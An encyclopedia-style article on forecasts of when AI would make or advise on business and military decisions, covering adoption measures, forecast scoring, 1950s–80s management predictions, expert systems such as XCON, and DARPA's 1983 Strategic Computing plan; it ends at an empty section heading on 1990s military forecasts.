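# Forecasts of when advanced AI will be widely used in business and military decisions

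## What is being forecast, and how a forecast is judged

Since at least 1958, researchers, companies and government agencies have predicted the year by which computers would make, or advise on, a large share of managers' and military officers' decisions. Artificial intelligence (AI) here means software that does work for which organisations otherwise rely on human judgement, such as weighing a loan application or picking out a vehicle in a drone's video. The predicted years range from some that are long past to 2045.

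The forecasts are hard to compare by date alone because they don't all predict the same thing. Some are about programs that recommend actions, and others are about programs that take them. "By 1990" may mean the year a laboratory gets a system to work or the year most companies rely on one, and forecasters often don't say which.

### Advisers and agents

An AI adviser analyses or recommends, while a person decides. For example, a bank's software might read a loan application and recommend refusal, leaving the decision to a loan officer. An AI agent carries out a series of actions towards a goal with little human input between steps. For example, a customer-service agent might read a complaint, look up the order, calculate the refund and pay it without an employee seeing the case first.

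Other things equal, AI advisers will probably spread earlier than agents that do the same work. A bank can use a mediocre adviser and rely on its loan officers to catch the errors, whereas a shop that lets an agent issue refunds pays for the agent's errors. However, an adviser whose recommendations staff approve without checking is close to being an agent.

The military counterpart of the loan recommendation is a suggested course of action, in which software uses reports on the enemy's position to recommend, for example, that a commander have a brigade cross the river further north. The counterpart of the automatic refund is an automatic engagement, in which a weapon finds and attacks a target with no further order. The US Department of Defense gives official definitions in *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). A weapon system is autonomous if, once activated, it can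 select and attack targets without further input from an operator. A semi-autonomous system attacks only the targets, or the specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Some autonomous systems have a human supervisor who can stop them, and the department exempts certain of these from its senior-level review, for instance when they protect a staffed base against a saturation attack. A forecast that "autonomous weapons will be in service by 2030" could therefore come true through a base's air defences, which is probably not what most readers would take it to mean.

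The directive covers weapon systems, and it is less clear how to classify software that suggests courses of action. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 analysis on the law and policy site Just Security, notes this uncertainty for software that processes incoming data and proposes plans to commanders. The definitions may also change. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 required the department to update the directive, and a week later US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the department's head about the risks of doing so in haste.

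A system's hardware does not determine which category it falls into. Anduril says its Altius drone can recognise and track targets by itself and hunt in coordination with other drones. But the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview, cited by Just Security, that an operator must make the final decision on whether to attack. Changing the drone's settings and the operator's orders could make it an agent without any advance in the technology.

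### Feasible, first used, widely used

Feasibility is the point when a system that can do a task first exists, whether or not anyone uses it. Deployment is the use of a system in an organisation's work, and first use is the earliest case. Wide use is deployment above a stated share of firms, units, staff, work hours or decisions. The deployment lag is the time between feasibility and wide use.

For the Israeli Harpy drone, these points are decades apart. From the early 1990s the Harpy could detect, attack and destroy enemy radar transmitters, and according to an article in Just Security it arguably met the Pentagon's technical definition of an autonomous weapon. A 1985 forecast that an autonomous weapon would be feasible by 1995 would have been right, but a forecast that offensive weapons of this kind would be standard equipment in the US forces by then apparently still would not have come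 true. As the same article interprets it, US policy does not currently authorise any fully autonomous offensive weapon, though the Pentagon has not directly said that it deploys none.

Even "in use" is ambiguous. The Department of Defense counts a weapon as fielded once it makes the weapon available for operational use, rather than for tests, exercises or experiments, so a weapon can count as fielded before anyone has used it in an operation. It is similarly unclear whether office software is in use when a company buys licences for all its staff but only a tenth of them log in.

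A forecast of wide use needs a unit as well as a percentage. The unit could be firms that use AI at all, staff who have access to it, hours of work in which it helps, or decisions that it informs or makes. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a US Federal Reserve note, compares three surveys from late 2025. About 18% of US firms used AI. About 78% of the labour force worked at a firm that used it, a figure that Allen treats as an upper bound on access. About 41% of workers used generative AI, which produces text or images, for their jobs, and 12% did so daily.

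The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) forecasts the share of US work hours that AI will assist. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the panel's 339 specialists from industry, universities and policy every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a median forecast of 18% for 2030. A prediction-market page that reuses the question, *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030*, gives the panel's figure for 2025 as 4%.

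| Unit of the count | United States, 2025 | Above half? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that use AI | 18% | No | Allen |
| Labour force at firms that use AI (upper bound on staff with access) | 78% | Yes | Allen |
| Workers who use generative AI for their jobs | 41% | No | Allen |
| Work hours in which generative AI assists | 4% (experts' forecast) | No | *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030* |

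If "widely used" means "above half", the United States had passed that mark by November 2025 on the most generous measure of access. The share of firms using AI was still far below half, and the median expert does not expect the share of hours involving AI to pass half before 2030. Two of the rows cover all kinds of AI and two cover only generative AI, but this explains little of the spread.

Much of the gap between 18% and 78% probably comes from differences in firm size. By Allen's figures, firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of US firms but have 56% of the jobs. If all of them used AI and no other firm did, the adoption rate would be 0.9% measured by firms and 56% measured by employees. A Census Bureau working paper, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), reports a smaller gap within a single survey, in which 18% of firms used AI, or 32% when firms are weighted by number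 of employees. Firms also count as users even if they use AI for only one purpose. The paper reports that 57% of the firms that had adopted AI used it in three or fewer business functions.

The wording of the survey question also affects the reported rate of AI use. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services". It then began asking about use in any business function. Allen notes that reported use in manufacturing jumped by 7.5 percentage points, or 159%, between the old series and the new. Actual use in factories probably didn't grow that much.

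Most of these forecasts are about decisions, but none of Allen's three surveys counts them. Gartner, a US research and advisory firm, came close in 2025 by forecasting the share of cases handled by AI. It predicted that AI agents would resolve 80% of common customer-service issues without a human by 2029, according to the headline in the reference list of *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026). That prediction depends heavily on which issues count as "common". A plain count of decisions also gives a five-dollar refund the same weight as the closure of a factory. If a bank's software approves millions of card payments while its directors decide on two mergers, the bank has automated nearly all its decisions by count, but none of the big ones.

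### Forecasts that someone can check

A forecast is a statement of what will happen, whereas a target is a date that an organisation sets for itself. In the chapter *Forecasting, planning and goals* of their online textbook (OTexts), Hyndman and Athanasopoulos distinguish forecasts, which are meant to be accurate, from goals, which are what one would like to happen. They add that people too often set goals without forecasting whether they are realistic. On 30 September 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the US defence department, ordered it to establish a pathway to an Autonomous Warfare Command by 1 October 2027, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Missing that date would not be a failed forecast, because the order includes no estimate of how likely the department is to meet it. Anyone who wants to turn such a date into a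 forecast has to add that estimate, ideally based on the department's record with earlier deadlines.

A resolution criterion is the rule, fixed in advance, that decides whether a forecast came true. The criterion for LEAP's question about work hours specifies the quantity (the percentage of US work hours in which generative AI assists), the years, and the source of the measurement, which is a future round of a study by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis or a similar study that an expert panel selects. Without a criterion, nobody can score a prediction such as "by 2030 AI will be central to management", because people could reasonably disagree in 2030 about whether widespread use of AI software was enough to make it true if people still sat on the board. Murphy and colleagues set up their panel because public debate about AI seldom produces forecasts precise enough to be proved false.

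Even when a question is carefully worded, a loose paraphrase can misrepresent the answers. The average expert on the panel predicted that, in 2030, 23% of the panel would judge that the state of AI most resembled a scenario of "rapid" progress. The panel's organisers at first reported this figure as if it were the probability of that scenario. A reader objected in a comment under the announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, that nobody had asked the experts for a probability, and the institute changed its report. Converting a guess about colleagues' opinions into a probability of the scenario would require further assumptions.

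Organisers of group forecasts usually publish the median, which is the middle answer, with half the forecasters above it and half below. The median is useful because one extreme answer barely changes it, but the median alone does not show how much the forecasters disagree.

Some forecasts are conditional, meaning they apply only if something else happens. One example is in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), which covers artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match skilled people across non-physical work. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panel members will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Summarizing this as "Experts expect AGI by 2050" leaves out the condition. Without it, the chance is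 about 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% by 2050 and about 0.8 × 0.75 = 60% by 2065, so the even-odds year falls somewhere between the two. These figures are approximate because multiplying the medians of separate answers may not give the median of the combined forecast. Superforecasters, people who were highly accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, gave the same 80% and a median of 2047.

### The Brier score and calibration

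A forecast stated as a probability can be scored by how close it came to the outcome, not just marked right or wrong. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) wanted a score that his fellow weather forecasters could not improve by stating something other than what they believed. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. Suppose the event is that half of US firms use AI by a certain date. If it occurs, a forecaster who gave it 10% scores (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81, and one who gave it 60% scores (0.60 − 1)² = 0.16. If it does not occur, they score 0.01 and 0.36. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25 on every question.

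Misstating the chance of an event worsens a forecaster's expected score under this rule. If the true chance is p and the forecaster states q, the expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Only the first term depends on q, and it is smallest when q equals p. If the true chance is 60%, stating 60% gives an expected score of 0.24, while stating 100% gives 0.40. Kolassa's *The Brier score and its decomposition* sets out this version of the rule, which is now common. Brier added up the squares for both outcomes, rain and no rain, so his scale runs from 0 to 2 and his scores are twice as large.

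Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. About 70% of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance will happen. Brier grouped 85 rain forecasts by stated probability and found that it rained only half the time when the forecasters had put the chance at 80% or more. Forecasts can be well calibrated and still be unhelpful. In another of Brier's examples, it rained on three occasions out of ten. Someone who said 30% each time would have been perfectly calibrated but no help in deciding when to carry an umbrella. Those forecasts would have scored 0.21 on the modern scale, worse than the actual forecasts, which scored roughly 0.10.

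A forecast that names a single year for AI's use in management or war may take decades to check, whereas a weather forecast can be checked within hours. Even then, a single result is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. If an event given a 10% chance happens, the forecaster may have judged poorly, or this may be the one time in ten. A forecast that gives a year without a probability can't be given a Brier score unless the reader supplies the probability.

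Forecasters have used four main methods to reach their dates. In expert judgement, people who know a field say what they expect, alone or in a survey. In a scored panel, organisers put questions with resolution criteria to a standing group and can later check each member's record. Extrapolation extends a measured trend along a straight line or an S-shaped adoption curve. A scenario is a detailed account of how events could unfold, and its writers may or may not say how likely they think it is. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that most of the writing on AGI forecasts appears on research organisations' blogs, in forums and on prediction markets rather than in academic journals. Much of it has therefore probably never been peer reviewed.

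## Predictions that computers would make managers' decisions, 1958–1995

One or two experts made each of the earliest dated forecasts about computers in management, and all of the dates have passed. Large US companies were only starting to install computers in the late 1950s, and the historian Thomas Haigh writes that many used them to automate their most routine administrative work. Some academics already expected far more. *Automatic Management*, an early article in the journal *Management Science*, forecast that scientific research would make management increasingly automatic. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, wrote that computers were about to reach the core of a manager's job, exercising judgement and intuition (the passage appears in Myers, *The Impact of Computers on Management*).

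### Leavitt and Whisler on middle managers

Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler published "Management in the 1980s" in the *Harvard Business Review* in November 1958. They predicted that by the late 1980s large companies would have fewer middle managers and that top managers would do more of the creative work. They also expected headquarters to take back decisions it had passed down to the divisions.

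They reasoned that the head of a large company could not follow its operations in person and relied on layers of middle managers to analyse information and pass it up. If computers and the mathematical methods of management science took over that work, top managers could monitor and control the company more directly. The computer in this forecast is closer to an adviser than an agent, because decisions move from middle managers to senior ones and not to a machine.

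Myers cites the article as an example of predictions that extrapolated the rapid development of the 1950s into the 1980s. That may be a fair description of its view of technology, but Leavitt and Whisler's predictions about company structure went against the trend in 1958, when companies were decentralising and hiring large numbers of middle managers. Leavitt also knew that the dating was uncertain. In *The Manager Of Tomorrow*, a talk about future managers, Leavitt (1963) said that the hardest part was deciding how far ahead "tomorrow" lay.

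For more than twenty years the critics seemed to be right. By the late 1970s most large organisations had computerised billing and payroll, and many used computers to control inventory, but senior managers were in no danger of losing their jobs to machines. But between 1979 and 1988, by one estimate, organisations cut more than a million managers and staff professionals. One large oil company cut its management by 40%, and a large manufacturer cut its middle management by 30%.

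These cuts support the forecast less strongly than they appear to. Companies were also hiring, so a count of job cuts doesn't show that middle management as a whole shrank. The oil company's president asked for a better management control system within weeks after the cuts, so the resulting software can't have prompted them. It did the work of scores of analysts and mid-level managers, and probably helped the company cope with a smaller staff. The manufacturer was trying to bring new products to market faster and more cheaply.

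Leavitt and Whisler were half right about centralisation. Headquarters did get better control, but Leavitt and Whisler had not foreseen the microcomputer, which gave local managers better information too. Decision-making became more decentralised at both the oil company and the manufacturer, and the remaining line managers had more responsibility than before.

The forecast gave no number, so it is hard to say how large a fall in middle management would have been enough to confirm it. *Will Management Be Automated By 1975*, another piece in *Management Science*, shows how much the answer can depend on the definition of automation. It answers yes if automation means planning systems, investing in the latest machines, reacting quickly to customers, or using mathematics beyond simple arithmetic. A company could have met all of those conditions while its managers still made every decision themselves.

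### Simon on what computers could do and what companies would do

Simon taught at what was then the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh. For the tenth anniversary of its business school, the editors of a 1960 volume asked him to answer "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?" In his essay, he looked ahead to 1985. The economist Richard Langlois (2002) quotes it at length in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*.

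Simon wrote that it would be technically possible within "much less than twenty-five years" to substitute machines for every human function in organisations. He said it would be surprising if computers did not match the brain's problem-solving within a decade, though he thought replacing eyes, hands and legs was much further off. But he added that the ability to build machines that think and decide "says nothing of how we shall use them".

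How companies used the machines would depend on comparative advantage, the principle that work should go to whoever is *relatively* better at it, even if someone else is better at everything. In one of Simon's examples, computers make investment decisions a hundred times faster than executives but handle employees' grievances only ten times faster, with decisions of the same quality. The company would use computers for the investment decisions and leave the grievances to the executives.

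Even when a computer can do two tasks, the price of computer time can determine which of them a company automates. Suppose, with invented prices, that an executive costs $20 an hour. An hour of computer time then replaces $2,000 worth of executive time on investment decisions, but only $200 worth on grievances. If computer time costs $500 an hour, the company saves money by automating the investment decisions but loses money by automating the grievances. If the price falls to $100, it saves money by automating both, unless computer time is so scarce that the investment decisions use all of it. So Simon's division of labour holds only while computers are expensive or scarce enough.

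Simon and Newell had already made this distinction between feasibility and deployment in RAND's *What have computers to do with management?* (1959). They expected that, as programmers solved the technical problems, the choice between a person and a computer would depend less on feasibility and more on economic and other consequences.

The technical forecasts failed. Langlois remarks that the 1970s did not bring computers that duplicated human cognitive skills, and in 2002 he still thought it debatable whether anyone had built one. Simon gave no probabilities, but saying "it would be surprising" if something did not happen suggests he thought it at least 90% likely. If so, his ten-year forecast has a Brier score of 0.81 or worse, while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. But in a 1994 interview Simon maintained that all his predictions had come true except the one that a computer would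 beat the human chess champion.

Langlois nevertheless argues that the essay holds up remarkably well, because people still do the work that calls for judgement in ambiguous situations while machines do the well-defined tasks. He seems right about the economics, but that part of the essay contains no prediction of when anything will happen, so it doesn't support the essay's dates. Its account of how people and machines divide work would still be sensible if computers had advanced half as fast.

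In 1965 Simon made his best-known forecast, that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work a man can do". This wording comes from AGIRecord's *simon-1965*, a web page on failed AI predictions, which cites Simon (1965), *The shape of automation for men and management*. The word "capable" limits the forecast to what machines would be able to do, though people often quote it as a prediction of mass automation. The forecast was still wrong, because no machine in 1985 came close to being able to do all the work a person can.

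### What companies expected of expert systems

The AI programs that companies bought in the 1980s were much narrower. These expert systems held a specialist's knowledge as hand-written rules, for example that an order with a certain disk drive also needs a certain cable, and applied the rules to one case at a time. Companies used them for advice on credit, configuration and repair, and the US defence department planned others for pilots and commanders.

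Earlier programs had searched through possible solutions to a problem, but the number of combinations often grew too fast for the computer. Researchers concluded that knowledge of the subject could matter more than the method of search, which led to expert systems. According to the US National Bureau of Standards (1982), these systems had been confined to academic laboratories in the 1970s but were becoming cost-effective and starting to enter commercial use.

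Forecasters disagreed about how far expert systems would spread. Butler Cox (1983), a British consultancy, told its clients that the technique was still primitive and would not revolutionise data processing in the next five years. But Butler Cox (1987) described expert systems as a major step forward, already in use in many business sectors, and warned of a "limited window of opportunity" to gain an advantage from them. The market researchers at INPUT (1985) were certain that people would first overrate expert systems and then undervalue them, a cycle they took from a remark by Ada Lovelace about Charles Babbage's planned computer in the nineteenth century. They admitted that they didn't know which stage the technology had reached, so their forecast was of little use to anyone deciding when to invest.

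The cautious forecast of 1983 proved more accurate than the enthusiastic claims of 1987. The phrase "in use in many business sectors" can be true even if each sector has only a few systems. In mid-1987 working expert systems were still rare in financial services, and many described as operational turned out to be trials. A British survey by d'Agapeyeff and Hawkins found that the projects in operation were relatively simple in form and scope.

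Expectations nevertheless kept rising. *The Rise of the Expert Company* (Feigenbaum 1988) collected cases from IBM, American Express, Toyota, Du Pont and others. In one poll from about that time, every large company expected to have at least one expert system in regular use by late 1989. A company could meet that expectation and still make almost all of its decisions without an expert system.

Sales forecasts were inaccurate. One forecast was $4 billion, but the market proved smaller by an order of magnitude, according to Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*. Even the figures for current sales were uncertain. *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?*, a Cutter Information Corp. newsletter article from about 1990, relied partly on what vendors chose to report about their sales and customers, and described its methodology as "less than scientific".

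### XCON, a system that worked

Configuring orders at Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer maker in Massachusetts, was a task that suited an expert system. A typical order for one of its VAX computers had about 90 components, including cabinets, drives and cables, and many rules governed which could go together. Salespeople made mistakes, and some customers received hardware without the right cables. According to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, the company first tried to write a conventional program for the task and failed. It then turned to John McDermott, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University.

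McDermott's program, XCON, started from the customer's order. At each step it looked for a rule that matched the partly finished configuration and applied it, until the specification was complete. The rules usually gave the right next step, so the program seldom had to try alternatives. The version Digital received in 1980 had about 750 rules. It could configure many orders, but the company had to correct and extend it before it became dependable, and it eventually grew to about 2,500 rules.

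By 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy and was saving Digital an estimated $25 million a year, through faster assembly and by giving away fewer parts to make up for technicians' errors. If the accuracy figure refers to whole orders, XCON got between 1,600 and 4,000 of them wrong. Digital evidently found that tolerable, since *Time*'s *Putting Knowledge to Work* reports that XCON came to configure almost every computer the company sold. It also reports that for several years XCON was the only expert system in commercial use by which other companies could judge the technology. *A Natural History of Expert Systems* (1989) found it still in use at the end of the decade.

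XCON therefore met a demanding standard for wide use, handling nearly all decisions of one kind, but only within one company. Technical staff had previously made those decisions, such as which cable to use, and they were very different from the work requiring judgement and intuition that Simon and Newell had written about in 1958.

Simon's 1960 essay helps explain why XCON succeeded and why it was expensive to maintain. He wrote that designers can get a mechanism to work in a complex environment either by making it adaptable or by simplifying the environment until a rigid mechanism will do. Langlois gives the example of railway companies, which laid tracks because a locomotive can't cross open country. A parts catalogue with fixed compatibility rules is a similarly simple environment for a program. But a computer maker's catalogue changes, and each change can make some of the rules wrong.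 Middlesex University notes that XCON needed expensive rewriting to keep it in operation.

### Why companies abandoned working systems

T. Grandon Gill checked what had become of the first wave of business expert systems. He traced by telephone an important subset of the commercial applications listed in a 1987 catalogue. By 1992 companies had abandoned most of these systems or let them fall into disuse, and about a third were still thriving. If the losses came at a steady rate, companies gave up about 20% of the surviving systems each year for five years.

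The true survival rate for all expert systems may have been lower, because companies were more likely to get a system into a catalogue if they were proud of it, and Gill could more easily trace systems still in use. But companies also replace ordinary software, and without a comparison group one can't conclude from the figure of one third that expert systems did unusually badly.

Gill's data suggested that many systems were short-lived mainly for managerial reasons, rather than because they failed to meet technical or economic objectives. Users did not accept a system, its developers left, the company handled the move from development to maintenance badly, or the company's priorities shifted.

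These could end the use of a system that gave good advice. For example, a bank's lending rules might change after the programmer who wrote its credit-advice program has left. If nobody else understood the program's rules well enough to revise them, its advice would no longer match the bank's policy, and loan officers would stop consulting it even though it still worked as designed.

The line between managerial and technical causes is less clear than Gill's summary implies. A program that only its author can safely change has a technical weakness as well as a staffing problem. Digital kept XCON going because it had people who could correct and extend the rules, and because the system saved $25 million a year, which could pay for them. A permanent team would have been harder to justify for a smaller system that saved one department some time.

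High rates of abandonment also make counts of launched systems overstate how many are in use. Suppose companies launch 100 expert systems a year and give up 20% of the existing ones each year. After ten years they have launched 1,000, but only about 450 are in use, and at that pace the number in use will never exceed 500. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* drew on articles published over fourteen years and found records of 440 systems in use. If companies abandoned those systems at close to the rate in Gill's sample, far fewer than 440 were still running in 1993.

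## The 1983 US plan for AI advisers to pilots and commanders

While companies were trying out their first expert systems, the US defence department was planning much larger ones. *Strategic Computing* (1983), a ten-year plan from the department's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), proposed computers that would drive a reconnaissance vehicle, advise a fighter pilot and help a naval commander run a battle. DARPA intended to fund the research that would make its forecast come true, whereas Simon had only predicted what computers would do.

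The plan forecasts when certain capabilities would be feasible, such as software that recognises spoken sentences by 1988, but it gives no year by which pilots or commanders would commonly use these machines. Its only statement about deployment is that success would lead to a new generation of military systems.

The first five years would cost about $600 million according to the plan's summary, but about $500 million according to a later chapter. DARPA had fixed budgets for only three of those years, at $50 million, $95 million and $150 million. The higher figure is probably the intended one, because reaching it would take about $150 million in each of the other two years, which matches the peak rate given elsewhere in the plan. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history that DARPA commissioned and later stopped funding, puts the extra spending between 1983 and 1993 at $1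 billion.

### Three machines for three services

DARPA opened its case for the programme with a radar failure in a recent war. Four aircraft approached a computer-controlled radar together and then split up in four directions. The radar tracked the point midway between them until it had lost all four. The fix was logically simple but took several days because programmers had to write and test it at home and then send it to the front. DARPA expected expert systems to adapt much faster, since people could change their rules quickly.

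The army was to get an autonomous land vehicle, an AI agent that would plan a route from a digital map, drive up to 50 km cross-country at up to 60 km/h, steer around obstacles, identify targets and report back. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group formed in the early 1980s out of concern about nuclear war, suspected the vehicle would soon become a robot tank.

The Pilot's Associate, for the air force, was mainly an adviser. The pilot would talk to it, and it would monitor the aircraft's systems, warn of developing faults, assess threats and suggest tactics. But the pilot could also tell it in advance to take certain actions by itself, such as adjusting the controls if the enemy damaged a wing.

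The navy's battle-management system comes closest to the AI adviser defined earlier. It would display the forces in the area and list the enemy's possible intentions in order of likelihood. It would then propose courses of action, simulate each one and explain how the likely results compared. Once the commander had chosen one, it would write and distribute the operation plan and check events against the simulation. According to the 1983 plan, no existing system directly helped commanders to generate options or weigh uncertain outcomes. DARPA expected the same technology, with different data, to serve army commanders from battalion to corps level.

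### How DARPA arrived at its numbers and dates

The planners worked backwards from the three machines to the abilities each needed, such as vision or speech recognition, then to the computer speeds those abilities required, and finally to the new chips those computers needed. They scaled up from laboratory experiments to estimate that navigation for the land vehicle would take about 6,500 rules, applied at 7,000 a second. Expert systems at the time averaged about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 a second. The battle-management system would need about 20,000 rules.

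Vision needed the largest increase in speed. The planners cited a university robot that stopped after each metre of corridor and took 15 minutes to analyse the scene again. It would have needed a computer about 900 times as fast to move at a walking pace of a metre a second, and one about 15,000 times as fast to move at 60 km/h, even if open country were no harder to interpret than a corridor. The vehicle's computers also had to weigh less than 200 to 500 pounds and use less than a kilowatt of power.

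The plan then gave each ability a series of dated goals, by US fiscal year.

| Year | Vision | Speech | Written language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Recognise crude objects in simple terrain | 100 words from one known speaker, in severe noise | Understand some commands and database queries |
| 1988 | Match landmarks to a map in simple terrain | Sentences from a 1,000-word vocabulary, in low noise | Understand paragraph-length reports on air threats |
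| 1989 | | 200 words of connected speech from any speaker, in severe noise | |
| 1990 | Recognise landmarks and obstacles in complex terrain | | Hold a conversation about a planning task |
| 1992 | Carry out reconnaissance in changing surroundings | Sentences from any speaker, 10,000-word vocabulary | |
| 1993 | | | Support several planners, using streams of text |

The plan also set deadlines for hardware. For example, it called for computers that process signals from radar and other sensors to reach a billion operations a second by 1986 and a trillion by the end of the decade.

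These dates are partly forecasts and partly targets. According to Roland and Shiman, DARPA asked specialists to predict where their fields could be in five or ten years with enough money, and told them to be ambitious without promising the impossible. Most belonged to the research community DARPA already funded, so they had an interest in the plan's approval. Clinton Kelly, who ran the land vehicle project, thought the vision researchers' answers were too conservative and "sort of added twenty percent". The researchers objected, and the two sides settled on a schedule that Kelly still thought too easy and the researchers thought too hard. Kelly wanted the vehicle's deadlines to speed up the research, which is a good reason to set a target but makes the dates less reliable as forecasts.

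The agency's leaders also disagreed about whether the plan should name applications. Robert Kahn, who directed its computing office, wanted to fund the underlying technology and let uses emerge. He suspected that some lines of research would never lead to machine intelligence, and thought it unrealistic to aim them at particular products in advance. Robert Cooper, the agency's director, believed that Congress and the armed services would not pay for a programme described in terms of chips and processors. While Kahn was in hospital in September 1983, Cooper had Lynn Conway, a computer scientist who had just joined the agency, rewrite the plan around its military uses.

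Cooper was right about the politics. Congress was worried about Japan's Fifth Generation programme in advanced computing, and one senior congressional aide urged DARPA to spend substantially more than the $50 million it had requested for 1984. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, a history of the three projects, credits them with helping the agency win a larger computing budget. The schedule was written partly to persuade Congress, so it is weak evidence of what its authors actually expected.

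### Why a chain of milestones is fragile

The planners scheduled the hardware and software for each demonstration to be ready at the same time. The battle-management system depended on at least five advances: much larger expert systems, software that understood written English, speech recognition, faster parallel computers, and chips that could survive radiation in space. The plan gives no probabilities, but if each advance had an independent 80% chance of arriving on time, the chance of all five doing so would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

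So all five project managers could have truthfully reported that their own part would probably be ready on time, even though the whole system would probably be late. For the whole system to have an 80% chance of being ready on time, each part would have needed a chance of nearly 96%. The commander would also have had to wait for the slowest part. If four parts had arrived in 1990 and the fifth in 1995, the system would not have been finished until 1995.

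The assumption of independence probably makes 33% too low. Speech, language and expert systems all needed faster computers, so they would have tended to succeed or fail together. If all five advances had been certain to succeed or fail together, the chance of the whole system working would have been 80%. However, a shared failure would also have affected the other two applications, so having three projects protected DARPA less than if their chances had been independent.

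The agency could also have met a deadline by replacing a missing part with computers or software already on the market, but then the demonstration would not have shown that the new technology worked. Roland and Shiman ask how managers could begin to design the applications before the technology for them existed. A July 1983 draft of the plan admitted that success would depend on "technological breakthroughs", which are hard to schedule. The October version included a disclaimer that its charts were an open framework, with room for whatever technologies turned out best. This was sensible research management, but it also made it easier for the agency to miss the dates without anyone having to call the plan wrong.

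In 1984, two members of a Defense Science Board panel advising the department on military uses of the technology doubted that AI was as ready as the plan suggested. They were Frederick Brooks, who had led software development for IBM's System/360 computers, and Robert Everett, who had worked on the SAGE air defence system. Everett thought the forces needed a better understanding of their problems more than they needed computing power. Brooks feared "wasting a generation of our brightest young scientists" on problems that were not yet ready to be solved, and recommended powerful microcomputers, which the market was already improving. Roland and Shiman credit him with foreseeing an important trend that the programme missed.

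### What the programme achieved

Roland and Shiman judged that the programme never produced the machine intelligence it had promised, though it had some remarkable technical successes. By 1993 its managers had dropped the weaker parts and regrouped the stronger ones under the name "high performance computing".

Speech recognition and language understanding benefited from faster computers, and both found practical military and commercial uses. Vision did worst of the abilities in the plan. In 1987, projections for the second half of the programme no longer included reconnaissance in changing surroundings, which the original plan had scheduled for 1992. Computers could process the incoming images, but nobody had found methods for interpreting them as quickly and accurately as people do. The planners had calculated how many instructions per second vision would need, as though the obstacle were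 computing speed. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, suggests that many of the programme's goals were premature, which seems right about vision but too harsh on speech.

The work on expert systems partly succeeded. The agency had hoped for a general tool to which any specialist could add knowledge, but it did not get one. Systems that programmers built for a single purpose did improve, and the applications came to rely on them. Frederick Hayes-Roth, a specialist in expert systems, wrote in 1993 that the current generation had "no hope" of producing robust, general, human-like intelligence.

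The failure in vision was the most damaging one for the land vehicle, which needed vision to drive across country. In August 1984 the agency gave the aerospace company Martin Marietta a 42-month contract worth $10.6 million to build the vehicle, with an option for another two years. The University of Maryland supplied an early vision system so that the vehicle could run in time for its first demonstration. The vehicle's main purpose was reconnaissance, a goal set for 1992, but the agency gave up that goal about five years before it was due.

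It is harder to say whether the Pilot's Associate met its goals. The air force planned it in 1985 and 1986 as five cooperating expert systems, for mission planning, aircraft status, threats, tactics and communication with the pilot. An air force scientist recalled that the contract's statement of work became "an almost philosophical document", without detailed performance requirements. This gave the researchers freedom but left the contract with no fixed standard for success. The 1983 plan had proposed comparing pilots' combat performance with and without the associate on an instrumented range, which would have been a much better criterion.

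The navy's battle-management work depended less on all the new technology being ready at the same time. It started with existing computers, and the developers planned to add faster ones as they became available, so a delay would have limited what the system could do without stopping the work. The developers set up a test system near the operations centre at the Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Pearl Harbor. It received the same data as the headquarters but could not affect real operations. Naval officers tried it and told the developers what to change. The plan again included five expert systems, which would track the readiness of ships, compare US and hostile forces, simulate campaigns, write operation plans and help with strategy. Having officers test software on live data is closer to deployment than a laboratory demonstration is, but it is not the same as commanders relying on the software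 for their decisions.

A second navy project put battle-management software aboard ship. It continued earlier work by Allen Newell, Simon's co-author, and colleagues on a system for running an aircraft carrier's operations below decks. When someone asked Newell how much AI that earlier system contained, he answered "none". Roland and Shiman report that AI purists commonly refused to count anything practical as AI. Under that rule, no forecast of AI in military use could come true, so a fair count has to be based on what the software does.

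Defenders of the investment in military AI point to DART, a logistics planner that US forces used around the time of the 1991 Gulf War, and some claim that it repaid the investment. Whether it did depends on what counts as the investment, which could be the $1 billion for Strategic Computing or everything DARPA had ever spent on AI. It also depends on what the same planning would have cost without DART, which is hard to establish for a war that happened once. Without both figures, the claim is evidence that people valued DART, but it doesn't establish that DART paid for the research.

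Even if the claim is true, it does little to show that the 1983 schedule was realistic. Logistics was not one of the three applications, and the plan mentions it only as a further use for the battle-management technology. DART's success would fit better with Kahn's view that good technology would lead to useful applications, whether or not the agency had picked them in advance. But the Defense Science Board panel did recommend logistics as an application in 1984.

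## Military technology forecasts made in the 1990s for 2020

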